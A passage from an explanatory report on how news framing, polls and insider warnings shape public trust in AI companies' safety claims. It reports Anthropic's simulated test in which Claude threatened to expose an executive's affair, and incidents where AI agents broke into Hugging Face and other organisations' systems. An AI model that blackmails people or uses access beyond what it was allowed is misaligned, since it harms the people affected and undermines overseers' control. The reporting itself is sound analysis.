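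The fifth packet contained unedited excerpts about the dangers of AI: an overview of catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, a New York Times article on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and an Anthropic article about simulated blackmail. It was included to check whether a single session could change these answers at all. If this packet had changed nothing, finding no effect of wording would have been uninformative.

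Of 900 responses, the researchers kept the 815 from people who got at least seven of nine comprehension questions right. The table shows the average change between the two surveys. The first three measures use five-point scales, and the last runs from 0 to 1.

| | LLM, human-like | LLM, neutral | Recommendation, human-like | Recommendation, neutral | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers analysed | 175 | 162 | 191 | 190 | 97 |
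| AI is good for society | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.40 |
| Safety testing works | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.32 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.14 |
| AI will replace human workers | +0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The question about society is the easiest to interpret because its wording was the same in both surveys. Readers of the catastrophe packet became 0.40 points more negative, while the other readers became about 0.10 points more positive on average. The gap of 0.50 points is an eighth of the scale's range. The difference between human-like and neutral wording was zero for LLMs and about 0.05 points for recommendation systems.

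Hou and colleagues judged the evidence with Bayes factors, which here measure how many times more likely the results are if a packet had an effect than if it had none. The Bayes factor for the catastrophe packet was about 147,000 on the question about society and 37 on safety testing. The packet had little or no effect on how much people blamed users or AI companies for harm, or on whether they expected AI to replace workers.

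To test the effect of human-like wording, Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies and compared responses on 13 measures. On 12 of them, the evidence favoured no effect by a factor of 4 to 9. The result for the other, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. They also cite two earlier experiments in which similar changes of wording made no overall difference to people's judgements of AI products.

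This null result is less firm than it looks, because a Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers expect. Hou and colleagues set the expected effect at an eighth of each scale, about the size of the catastrophe packet's effect on the question about society. Their results are good evidence that wording has less effect than a packet of warnings, but weaker evidence that it has no effect. When they halved the expected size, the number of measures with clear evidence of no effect fell from seven to two for LLMs and from ten to three for recommendation systems. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the experiment could have missed a 0.1-point effect of wording on views of AI's effect on society.

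The comprehension test may also have distorted the LLM comparison. It excluded 38 of the 200 people who read the neutral LLM packet and 25 of the 200 who read the human-like one. If the neutral text was harder to follow, the people who remained in that group may have been more careful readers.

Agreement with statements about losing control of AI fell in every group, even among people who had just read about catastrophe. The second survey used more extreme statements, such as that humans may be unable to turn off advanced AI, and fewer people agreed with them. Every group saw the same statements, so the groups can still be compared fairly. Agreement fell by about 0.2 points less among readers of the catastrophe packet than among LLM readers. Hou and colleagues called the packet's effect on this measure inconclusive, but they compared its readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier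 answers. The comparison between groups suggests that the packet did increase fear of losing control.

The subject of the articles also mattered more than the wording. Agreement about losing control fell by about 0.35 points among people who had read about LLMs and 0.72 among those who had read about recommendation systems. That gap is three times the largest difference due to wording. This effect is closer to agenda-setting than to framing, because someone who has just read about Netflix probably thinks of film suggestions, which seem easy to control, when answering survey questions about "AI systems".

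### Do warnings of extinction distract from other harms?

Many critics of existential-risk warnings say the warnings draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and faked pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. All were American except 1,500 Britons in the May experiment.

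Participants saw five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed average ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating | February, 3,000 people | May, 3,000 people | June, 4,800 people |
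|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

\* Statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests.

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 6 or 7% of the length of the scale. In February they also made it seem more capable of immediate harm, which is the opposite of the distraction that critics worry about. The only result that supports the critics is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after adjustment and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In June, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

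These ratings don't fully test the critics' claim, because a person can rate two risks highly without having to choose between them. But attention is limited. A government office with ten staff can't assign all of them to both biased hiring software and rogue AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against individuals being distracted, but leave open whether existential-risk warnings divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

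Some critics make the broader claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which crowd out work on present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that this claim has problems too. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction. Even if the talk did attract money to AI, critics would still have to show that the money reduced work on present harms.

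People may also accept a warning and do nothing about it, which is a problem for campaigners. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They say concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and report that message tests with 1,063 people supported this.

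### What changed at a Harvard talk

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Soares and Kestin wrote up the results themselves in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

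About 180 people attended, and the analysis covers the 89 whose answers from before and after the event could be matched. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. But people chose from broad ranges, and the mean moved much less than the median, as it did in the AI Impacts surveys. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer.

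| Familiarity before the talk | People | Estimate rose | No change | Estimate fell | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by own description | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

(The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject.) People who knew less changed their estimates more. They had not started from lower estimates, so the difference isn't simply due to having more room to rise. A natural explanation is that the others had already heard the arguments and taken them into account. The fall among experts comes from two people and may mean nothing. The organisers also measured familiarity only after the talk, so someone impressed by the talk might have concluded that she had known very little before.

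Of the 35 people who changed their estimate, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it, which would be very unlikely if people were changing answers at random. But without a control group, it is unclear whether the arguments caused the rise. People answered the same questions again after an hour with a persuasive speaker and an audience that mostly agreed with him, and some may have given the answer that seemed expected, even though the survey was anonymous. A comparison group that attended a talk on another subject, or only read the book's argument, would have helped to separate these influences. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and if those who disagreed were more likely to leave early or ignore the second one, the measured rise is too large.

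The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched group agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 extinction statement. In earlier polls with the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. The results therefore can't show how a sceptical audience would react. Field's reading experiment, which included many sceptical experts, found no statistically significant change.

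### Whom journalists quote and what they cover

The technology industry is the main source for much AI news. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, a third of British articles about AI in 2018 relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. Tech Policy Press's *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* found that 67% of the people the New York Times quoted on AI worked in the commercial technology industry. Experts from outside the industry appeared less often, usually as sceptics.

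*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading American newspapers, found that their AI coverage was mostly cautious and focused on current uses, but was more positive when only a tool's makers or sellers discussed it. Some AI researchers see the press differently. Nieman Lab reports that one British professor of AI rated media coverage at about two out of ten, and that research on AI news partly supports him.

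Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, measured which harms the news covers. They used GPT-4o to identify and classify 36,793 descriptions of harm in 12,385 English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The table gives the share of American articles that mentioned each kind of harm, and an article could mention several kinds.

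| Kind of harm | All US outlets | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental | 37.3% | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misuse | 31.1% | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets covered different risks within the same category. Under misuse, right-leaning outlets reported that governments might make AI "woke", while left-leaning outlets reported that AI could spread far-right propaganda. Safety failures appeared in 20% of American articles. Left-leaning outlets typically covered AI being unreliable, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on dangerous capabilities and extinction. Readers of different outlets could therefore see the same number of stories about unsafe AI and come to fear different things. The sample excludes most paywalled articles,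 so it may not represent subscription newspapers well.

Public worries match this coverage only in part, so the amount of AI news on a subject is a poor guide to how many people tell pollsters it worries them. Economic and social harms, including job losses, are the most covered in the United States and among the most feared. Privacy is also a top public fear, but privacy and security ranked second to last in coverage across the six countries. People may have learned to worry about their data from years of leaks and targeted advertising that had little to do with AI.

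North American coverage of AI is more cautious than coverage elsewhere, but mainly because North American news is more negative in general. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 on other subjects, from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. In North America, 33% of the AI articles were negative, compared with between 13% and 15% in the other regions. However, 41% of the North American articles on other subjects were negative.

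Piper and Pearman also used language models to identify the lesson of each AI article. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary lesson, or 5.0 points after the researchers adjusted for how negative the articles were. The adjustment may go too far, because a fatal accident makes an article about it both negative and cautionary. The comparison with other news avoids that problem and is the stronger evidence for a general habit of negativity.

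Earlier studies reviewed by Piper and Pearman found that, before ChatGPT, journalists wrote far more about AI's effect on productivity than about ethics or regulation. Coverage then became more negative. AI's risks were already an established subject. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that the share of Wall Street Journal articles about them was low until 2016 and that they have been a persistent topic since. The articles in that study end in December 2025, and those studied by Piper and Pearman and by Allaham and colleagues end in autumn 2024, so none of the three studies can show how coverage changed after the break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026.

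### The AI that "blackmailed" an executive

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which describes a test where its model Claude threatened to tell an executive's wife and superiors about his affair. The story became widely known as a case of an AI blackmailing someone. That accurately describes the message Claude wrote, but there was no real victim. As Hou and colleagues explain in their comprehension questions, the experiments were artificial simulations designed to test the limits of the models' behaviour. They did not involve members of the public or a real company's systems.

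Someone who sees only "AI blackmails executive" could reasonably think this happened in a real office. The test supports only the narrower conclusion that a model can produce such a threat in a situation researchers built to put it under stress. It doesn't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use, much as Mythos's results on a weakened browser are limited evidence of what it could do to a real one.

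Some of the details a short headline leaves out would make the story less alarming, but one would make it more alarming. Models from several companies behaved in similar ways, so the problem wasn't limited to Claude.

Stating the conditions may not reassure people much. Hou and colleagues included an excerpt from the Anthropic article in their catastrophe packet and asked readers what kind of experiment it described. Of the 100 people who read the packet, 97 answered at least seven of the nine comprehension questions correctly, so most of them probably understood that the experiment was a simulation. They still became more negative about AI on average. But the packet also contained two other warnings, so this article may have contributed little to the change.

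### From one session to years of coverage

How long these effects last is unknown. Hou and colleagues questioned people straight after they read the material, Hoes and Gilardi in the same survey that showed them the headlines, and the Harvard organisers at the end of the event. The closest evidence on long-term effects is Gates's follow-up of AI researchers who had been interviewed. About half reported a lasting effect, but a long interview is very different from reading the news.

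A single session could understate the effect of years of coverage, because small changes can add up. Suppose someone reads one article a week, each article shifts her opinion by *e* points, and a share *r* of the accumulated shift survives to the following week. In the long run the total shift approaches

*e* / (1 − *r*)

If each weekly article shifts a reader's opinion by 0.02 points, far too little for Hou and colleagues to have detected, and 90% of the effect survives each week, the total approaches 0.2 points. That is half the fall that the catastrophe packet produced on the question about society. If only half the effect survives each week, the total never exceeds 0.04 points. A result from one session is compatible with either outcome unless *r*, the share of the effect that survives each week, is also measured.

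An experiment can also overstate the effect of news. Participants are paid to read every page and have to pass a test on it, while most people skim headlines and skip stories that don't interest them. Outside an experiment, people also come across opposing views, often on the same day. They tend to choose outlets they already agree with, which may strengthen their opinions more than it changes them. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has barely moved since 2023 despite three more years of coverage, which is consistent with limited effects.

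Earlier coverage makes the result on human-like wording especially hard to interpret. By 2026 most participants had used chatbots, and they had probably heard for years that AI "learns", "understands" and "hallucinates". If such wording had already strongly shaped both groups' views of AI, reading seven pages with or without it would change little, and the groups would give similar answers.

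## Whose safety claims do people believe, and why?

Three in four Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. They seem to doubt the companies' motives more than their technical skill, and most want AI companies to meet independent safety standards. Employees who warn of danger may be more believable than their employers, because they know the systems and sometimes give up money to speak. But there is little evidence that the insiders' warnings in September 2026 changed many minds.

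### Ability, benevolence and integrity

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that it will do something important to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. By this definition, a developer who accepts AI-written code only after testing it places little trust in the tool, because her tests have removed most of the risk. Someone who hears a company say "our model is safe to release" usually can't test that claim, so she has to judge whether the company is trustworthy.

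Mayer and colleagues think a person deciding whether to trust an AI company will look for ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular field, in this case finding dangerous behaviour in a model, which is a different skill from building a powerful one. Benevolence means wanting to do the person good for reasons other than profit. A benevolent company would delay a release if its tests were worrying, even with a competitor about to launch. Integrity means keeping to principles the person finds acceptable, such as publishing test results that make the company look bad.

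A serious lack of any one of these qualities can undermine trust. A company might sincerely make a false claim because its tests are poor, or it might have the skill to know that its claim is false and make it anyway. A firm that always puts profit first is predictable, but that reassures only people who approve of the principle.

Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when people have heard how someone treats others but don't yet know how he will treat them. Most of the public never gets past that stage with the head of an AI company. They have to rely on reports of whether the company has acted consistently with what it says, and on their general readiness to trust strangers. But their model describes relationships at work, such as the one between a mentor and a junior colleague, and people may judge a distant corporation differently.

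### Shared values

People may also skip most of this assessment and ask whether the speaker cares about the same things they do. Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, tested this idea by asking students at the University of Zurich about pesticides, nuclear power and an artificial sweetener. They defined social trust as willingness to rely on the people responsible for decisions about technology, health or the environment. The students' answers fitted a model in which shared values produce this trust, and trust makes a technology seem more beneficial and less risky.

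On this account, a listener will believe the claim "our model is safe to release" if she thinks the company weighs safety against speed as she would. The owner of a small software firm who badly wants better tools may find the company's judgement sensible. A teacher who thinks companies should wait until they understand their systems may think the company has set its standard too low, even if both have read the same test results.

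American politics provides some support for this. In *National AI Toplines* (2025), an online poll of 2,257 likely voters by the advocacy group Demand Progress, 18% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats trusted technology companies to give safety enough priority. Axios (2026) quotes John Gerzema, chief executive of The Harris Poll, as saying that AI firms other than Anthropic have "all shifted to the right" after a decade in which Big Tech seemed more progressive. If Republicans now see these firms as politically closer to them, the theory predicts that they will trust the firms more. But 58% of Republicans in the Demand Progress poll still distrusted the companies, so political values explain the difference between the parties better than the distrust they share.

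The direction of cause is also uncertain. A student who likes nuclear power may conclude that the people who run it share her values, instead of the other way round. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2006), in *Prior attitudes, salient value similarity, and dimensionality*, treat this link between trust and existing attitudes as a rival approach to the subject. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, later reviewed the research and concluded that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group. He also warned that most of the studies are surveys, which reveal little about cause.

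### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

*Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) reports research on nuclear power in which bad news lowered people's reported trust much more than good news raised it. Slovic called this the asymmetry principle. He attributed conflicts over risk to the American form of participatory democracy, together with technological and social changes that steadily destroy trust, rather than to public ignorance or irrationality.

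A simple calculation shows why a reasonable person might react this way. Suppose an honest company's safety claims prove true 99% of the time, and a careless company's 90% of the time. A true claim is 99/90, or 1.1, times as likely to come from the honest company, so it raises the odds that the company is honest by 10%. A false claim is ten times as likely to come from the careless company, so it divides those odds by ten. Because 1.1²⁴ is about 10, the company needs about 24 true claims to make up for one false one.

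AI companies face another difficulty because a safe release is hard to notice. If a company says a model is safe and nothing goes wrong, few people will remember the claim a year later. But if the model helps someone attack a hospital, every report of the attack will probably mention the claim.

People's existing opinions limit this effect. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain how various events would affect their trust in the regulation of genetically modified food. Bad news again counted for more than good news overall, but people with firm views, for or against, mostly interpreted events to fit those views. Among people in the middle, bad news had more effect than good news. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), which reports two surveys about nuclear power and the food supply, likewise found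 evidence that both the kind of news and people's earlier trust mattered.

Applied to AI, these results suggest that a false safety claim would do the most damage among people who hadn't made up their minds, because committed critics would see it as confirming their view and enthusiasts might excuse it as a single mistake.

### How much do people trust AI companies?

The most direct measure is a Quinnipiac University Poll from September 2026. Asked how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies, 45% of Americans said not at all, 29% said not so much, 21% said some, and 3% said a lot. Half the public chose one of the two middle answers. If Poortinga and Pidgeon's results carry over to AI, trust could still fall a good deal further.

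Other polls used different questions. The Straits Times reports the Reuters/Ipsos result on whether companies do enough to prevent harm. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) describes a poll commissioned by a consultancy that advises on technology and public opinion. TechRadar covers a CNBC poll of younger adults in *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* and a British poll in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*.

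| Poll | Respondents | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 1,202 US adults | 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 1,277 US adults | 73% worry that AI companies haven't done enough to prevent serious harm |
| Veleonis, May 2026 | 1,566 US registered voters | 59% choose none of eight companies, or are unsure, when asked which they trust most to develop AI responsibly |
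| Demand Progress, November 2025 | 2,257 likely US voters | 70% distrust technology companies to give safety enough priority, 12% trust them |
| CNBC/Generation Lab | 1,088 Americans aged 18–34 | Between 65% and 81% distrust each of nine industry figures to act responsibly on AI |
| YouGov UK | British adults | 59% have an unfavourable opinion of AI companies |

These questions measure related but different attitudes. The 73% who worry that companies do too little could include people who think the companies are honest but overwhelmed. In the Veleonis poll, someone who trusted all eight companies equally might have declined to pick one. YouGov's November question, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), asks about the leaders of major AI companies "in general", so a respondent who resents their wealth could give them a low rating without having a view on their safety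 tests. None of the findings in the table shows how many people would believe a particular statement, such as "our model is safe to release".

Many people seem to distrust AI companies without thinking them incompetent. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reported that in May 2026, large majorities said AI companies encourage people to use AI in order to gain power and replace human workers. Smaller majorities also saw scientific and medical progress, or making tasks simpler, as motives, so many people must think the companies have both selfish and useful aims. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that Americans' most positive associations with AI companies were practical: access to information and scientific research. The survey also asked whether the companies sincerely want to limit harm and are open about risks,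 but neither led the list.

In Mayer and colleagues' terms, people credit the companies with ability but doubt their benevolence and integrity. The Veleonis poll also shows how little trust carries over from one field to another. Google was the company voters most often named as the one they trusted most for both online search and responsible AI development, but 54% named it for search and only 10% for AI.

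Warning about AI doesn't clearly earn executives more trust. Among the voters in the Veleonis poll, negative views of Dario Amodei exceeded positive ones by 33 points, compared with 51 for Sam Altman and 66 for Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. The gap was only 3 points for Microsoft's Satya Nadella, so Amodei's lead over Altman and Zuckerberg is weak evidence that his warnings helped him. He had no such lead among the younger adults in the CNBC poll, where 75% distrusted him and about 70% distrusted Altman and Zuckerberg.

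Amodei called the industry's unpopularity "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in a post in August, according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026). He traced it to decades of suspicion of companies, governments and the technology industry. He doubted that a publicity campaign would help, but wrote that "actually curing cancer" might. A cure would demonstrate ability and perhaps good intentions, but it would be weaker evidence that a company would report a failed safety test. In the same article, Russell Brandom of TechCrunch gives a more specific reason for the distrust, which is that people remember what social media companies did to them.

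Britons are also sceptical of AI companies, but AI isn't the only industry they dislike. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that 59% have an unfavourable view of AI companies, compared with 54% for energy utilities, 52% for arms manufacturers and 64% for social media companies. Tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular.

### Who could vouch for a model?

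People who don't believe an AI company's safety claims might believe someone who has checked its work. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. But people who support such standards might still distrust an auditor paid by the company it was checking.

Many people want government to act on AI but don't expect it to act well. Two-thirds of the CBS News respondents thought government policy would certainly or probably fail to ensure appropriate use of AI. Among the Veleonis poll's voters, 58% wanted more federal regulation, yet 83% distrusted Congress to regulate AI responsibly. At least 41% of voters (58 + 83 − 100) therefore held both views, which can be consistent because a person may prefer a poor regulator to none.

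Younger Americans support regulation by experts almost as much as regulation by government. In the CNBC poll, 40% thought the federal government should set the rules for AI, 36% preferred "an independent expert body" and 8% wanted no regulation. There seem to be no comparable figures on how far people trust scientists or auditors to judge an AI model. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding* (Eiser and White, 2005) gives a reason to expect people to trust independent scientists more than companies. It summarises more than 50 years of research as showing that people trust those who seem knowledgeable, honest and similar to themselves, which is how many patients see their doctors. A scientist with no stake in the company might seem as knowledgeable as its staff and more honest, though not always more similar to the listener.

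There is also little direct evidence on whether developers trust AI companies, since Stack Overflow's trust question is only about the accuracy of AI output. The closest evidence may come from heavy users of AI. In Britain, 41% of daily AI users had a favourable opinion of AI companies and 34% had an unfavourable one, while 76% of non-users had an unfavourable opinion.

Developers use AI more than most people do, but they may not share daily users' goodwill toward it. That goodwill may again exist because people who dislike AI avoid it, which many developers can't do. The attitudes of people who choose to use a chatbot every day are therefore a poor guide to those of developers whose managers require them to use one.

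### Does distrust make people want regulation?

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found no statistically significant direct link between support for AI regulation and trust in technology firms, trust in government, or political ideology. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025, through the online panel provider Dynata, with quotas for age, sex and education. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to agree that it needs regulation, as were those who knew more about it.

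The analysis can miss an indirect effect, though. In simplified form, it estimates

support = a + b × perceived risk + c × trust in firms

and finds that c can't be distinguished from zero. This compares people with different levels of trust but the same level of perceived risk. If trust also makes AI seem less risky, as Siegrist and colleagues would expect, part of its effect is already contained in the first term. Suppose each extra point of trust lowers perceived risk by d points. The total effect of that point of trust on support is then c − b × d, which can be well below zero even if c is exactly zero. So distrust could still increase support for regulation by making AI seem more dangerous.

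Some people surely trust a firm and still want rules for it. In the Quinnipiac results, 24% of respondents had some or a lot of trust in AI leaders, and only 14% did not support independent standards. Even if all 14% came from the trusting group, that leaves 10% of respondents who both trust the leaders and support the standards, which is about two in five of those who trust them.

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features so that researchers can work out how much each feature matters. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, with three pairs each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally.

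People chose proposals for safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation, but chose proposals from governments only roughly 3 points more often than proposals from firms. These gaps somewhat understate the preferences, because in about 43% of comparisons both proposals had the same feature, so people's choices couldn't show a preference about it. Dividing by the remaining 57% gives gaps of about 21 and 5 points. When one proposal came from governments and the other from firms, people therefore chose the one from governments about 53% of the time.

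That is a surprisingly weak preference if people distrust AI companies as much as American polls suggest. One reason is that the average combines countries with very different preferences. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government, those in India and South Africa had no significant preference, and Brazilians leaned slightly towards the firms. People preferred government for uses in policing and warfare but had no clear preference for uses in the workplace. The results may reflect doubts about government as much as confidence in firms.

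Lundgren and Tallberg looked separately at people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job, a group that would include many developers. People in this group preferred government to firms more strongly than other people did, but prioritized safety over innovation less. If developers resemble the rest of the group, they would be more willing than most people to let AI advance quickly and less willing to let the companies write the rules. This is only a guess, because the group also includes lawyers, doctors and bankers.

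The trust measure also has limits. It covered technology companies in general, and it came after the nine comparisons, in which respondents had repeatedly considered whether such firms should write the rules.

### Warnings from inside the companies

Some of the best-known warnings about AI come from people who build it. In July 2026, insiders gave their warning in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research and stayed in his job, agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10%.

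Hubinger's estimate is further above those of surveyed AI researchers than the figures may suggest. Hubinger gave more than 10% to extinction alone, within a decade. The researchers' median in December 2024 was 10%, but their question also included permanent disempowerment, and most versions set no deadline.

People have good reasons to listen to insiders. Axios notes that labs work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on later models months ahead. Insiders may also have less reason to exaggerate than their employers. Mayer and colleagues cite research from the 1950s in which a speaker's credibility depended on expertise and on whether he had something to gain by lying. A chief executive who calls his product dangerous may attract investors, but an employee who resigns loses his salary. One who leaves after four months may also get no shares, because technology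 companies often give staff none until they have worked for a year.

Coxon and Hubinger are credible for different reasons. Coxon made a personal sacrifice to act on his words, which is evidence of integrity, but Axios calls him a "low-level" employee and he had little time to learn what Anthropic knew. Hubinger knows much more because of his position, but he still works for a company that he thinks is helping to create the danger, and critics can ask why. He could answer that making AI safe is his job and that leaving would not stop the company. That argument is consistent, but it is also convenient for him, as it is for Anthropic.

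Critics have other reasons for doubt. People who already fear AI are more likely to apply for jobs in AI safety, so their fears may date from before they saw anything confidential. Axios describes lab employees who spend their evenings and weekends with people equally preoccupied with AI, discussing whether it will cure cancer or destroy humanity. If a hundred of them agree after years of talking to one another, that is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgements. Many critics also see hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing" when a company warns about technology it is spending heavily to build. The marketing charge is more plausible for a company's announcement than for a resignation, though a resignation can also make the company's products seem powerful.

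Inside knowledge is most useful when outsiders can check it. An engineer who publishes a suppressed test report gives people something to examine even if they don't trust her. The Axios and Straits Times accounts of these warnings mention no new test result or document. They report two men's judgements, so listeners who don't share those judgements have to decide how far to trust the men.

### Did the insiders change minds?

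Coxon's warning received 142 million views on X in about a day and a half, according to Axios. That number measures how widely it spread, not how many people it persuaded. Scrolling past a post may count as a view, and one person can be counted several times. People who shared the warning to mock it also added to the total.

The polls show no clear effect. In September, answers to the repeated Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac questions changed no more than chance could explain. Neither question was about extinction, so beliefs about that could have changed unnoticed. Most of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents had followed the news of companies calling for a slowdown, but they may not have believed it.

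Polls couldn't isolate the effect of an insider's warning in such a busy month. An experiment could, by giving randomly chosen groups the same warning but attributing it to a chief executive in one group and to a current employee, a former employee or a university scientist in the others. Field's reading experiment came somewhat close, but his texts also differed in their arguments, so he couldn't separate the effect of the source from the effect of the arguments.

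Politicians responded to the September warnings, though several of those Axios quotes had already taken a position. Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for an AI "kill switch", and Senator Bernie Sanders, who arranged a briefing for senators, had earlier proposed a ban on superintelligence. Even Senator Ted Cruz, one of the loudest advocates in Washington of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed. However, Axios reports that the break-in at Hugging Face had already alarmed Washington, so Cruz may have been reacting to what AI agents had done as much as to what Coxon and Hubinger said.

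## What has damaged trust in AI companies' safety claims, and what might repair it?

AI companies have lost trust by failing to contain their own systems, dropping promises and being slow to tell the people affected. The most serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI has since let outside researchers examine some of its records and made further promises, but outsiders can check only part of what it says. No large survey seems to have asked developers whether these events changed their minds about the companies or AI.

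A company that can't keep a model inside a test environment lacks competence, and better engineering may help. Better engineering doesn't address a broken commitment, such as abandoning a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, or a lack of candour, such as knowing about a problem and not telling the people affected.

| Case | Who made it public | Delay | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | A journalist, May 2024 | At least a year | Candour |
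| OpenAI's promise of computing power | Former staff and journalists, May 2024 | About ten months after the promise | Broken commitment |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Anthropic, February 2026 | None | Withdrawn commitment |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI, July 2026 | Three days after the attack, then eight | Competence |
| Anthropic's breaches of three organisations | Anthropic, 30 July 2026 | Three to four months after the earliest | Competence |
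| Access to a Medicare portal | Australia's prime minister, September 2026 | About 14 weeks | Competence and candour |

### OpenAI in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to "superalignment", research on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It gave itself four years. The project's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, from unnamed sources, that the team never came close to receiving its 20%. OpenAI had not published a yearly schedule or accounts of its computing use, so outsiders could not notice the shortfall until people left.

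That same month Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he hadn't known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that carried his signature and gave the company similar powers. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms.

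The agreements damaged trust in OpenAI's safety claims more than their subject might suggest. Before they became public, an outsider could reason that if something were badly wrong at OpenAI, some former employees would have said so. Once people learned that those employees risked losing a great deal of money by speaking, their silence was no longer much evidence that nothing was wrong.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

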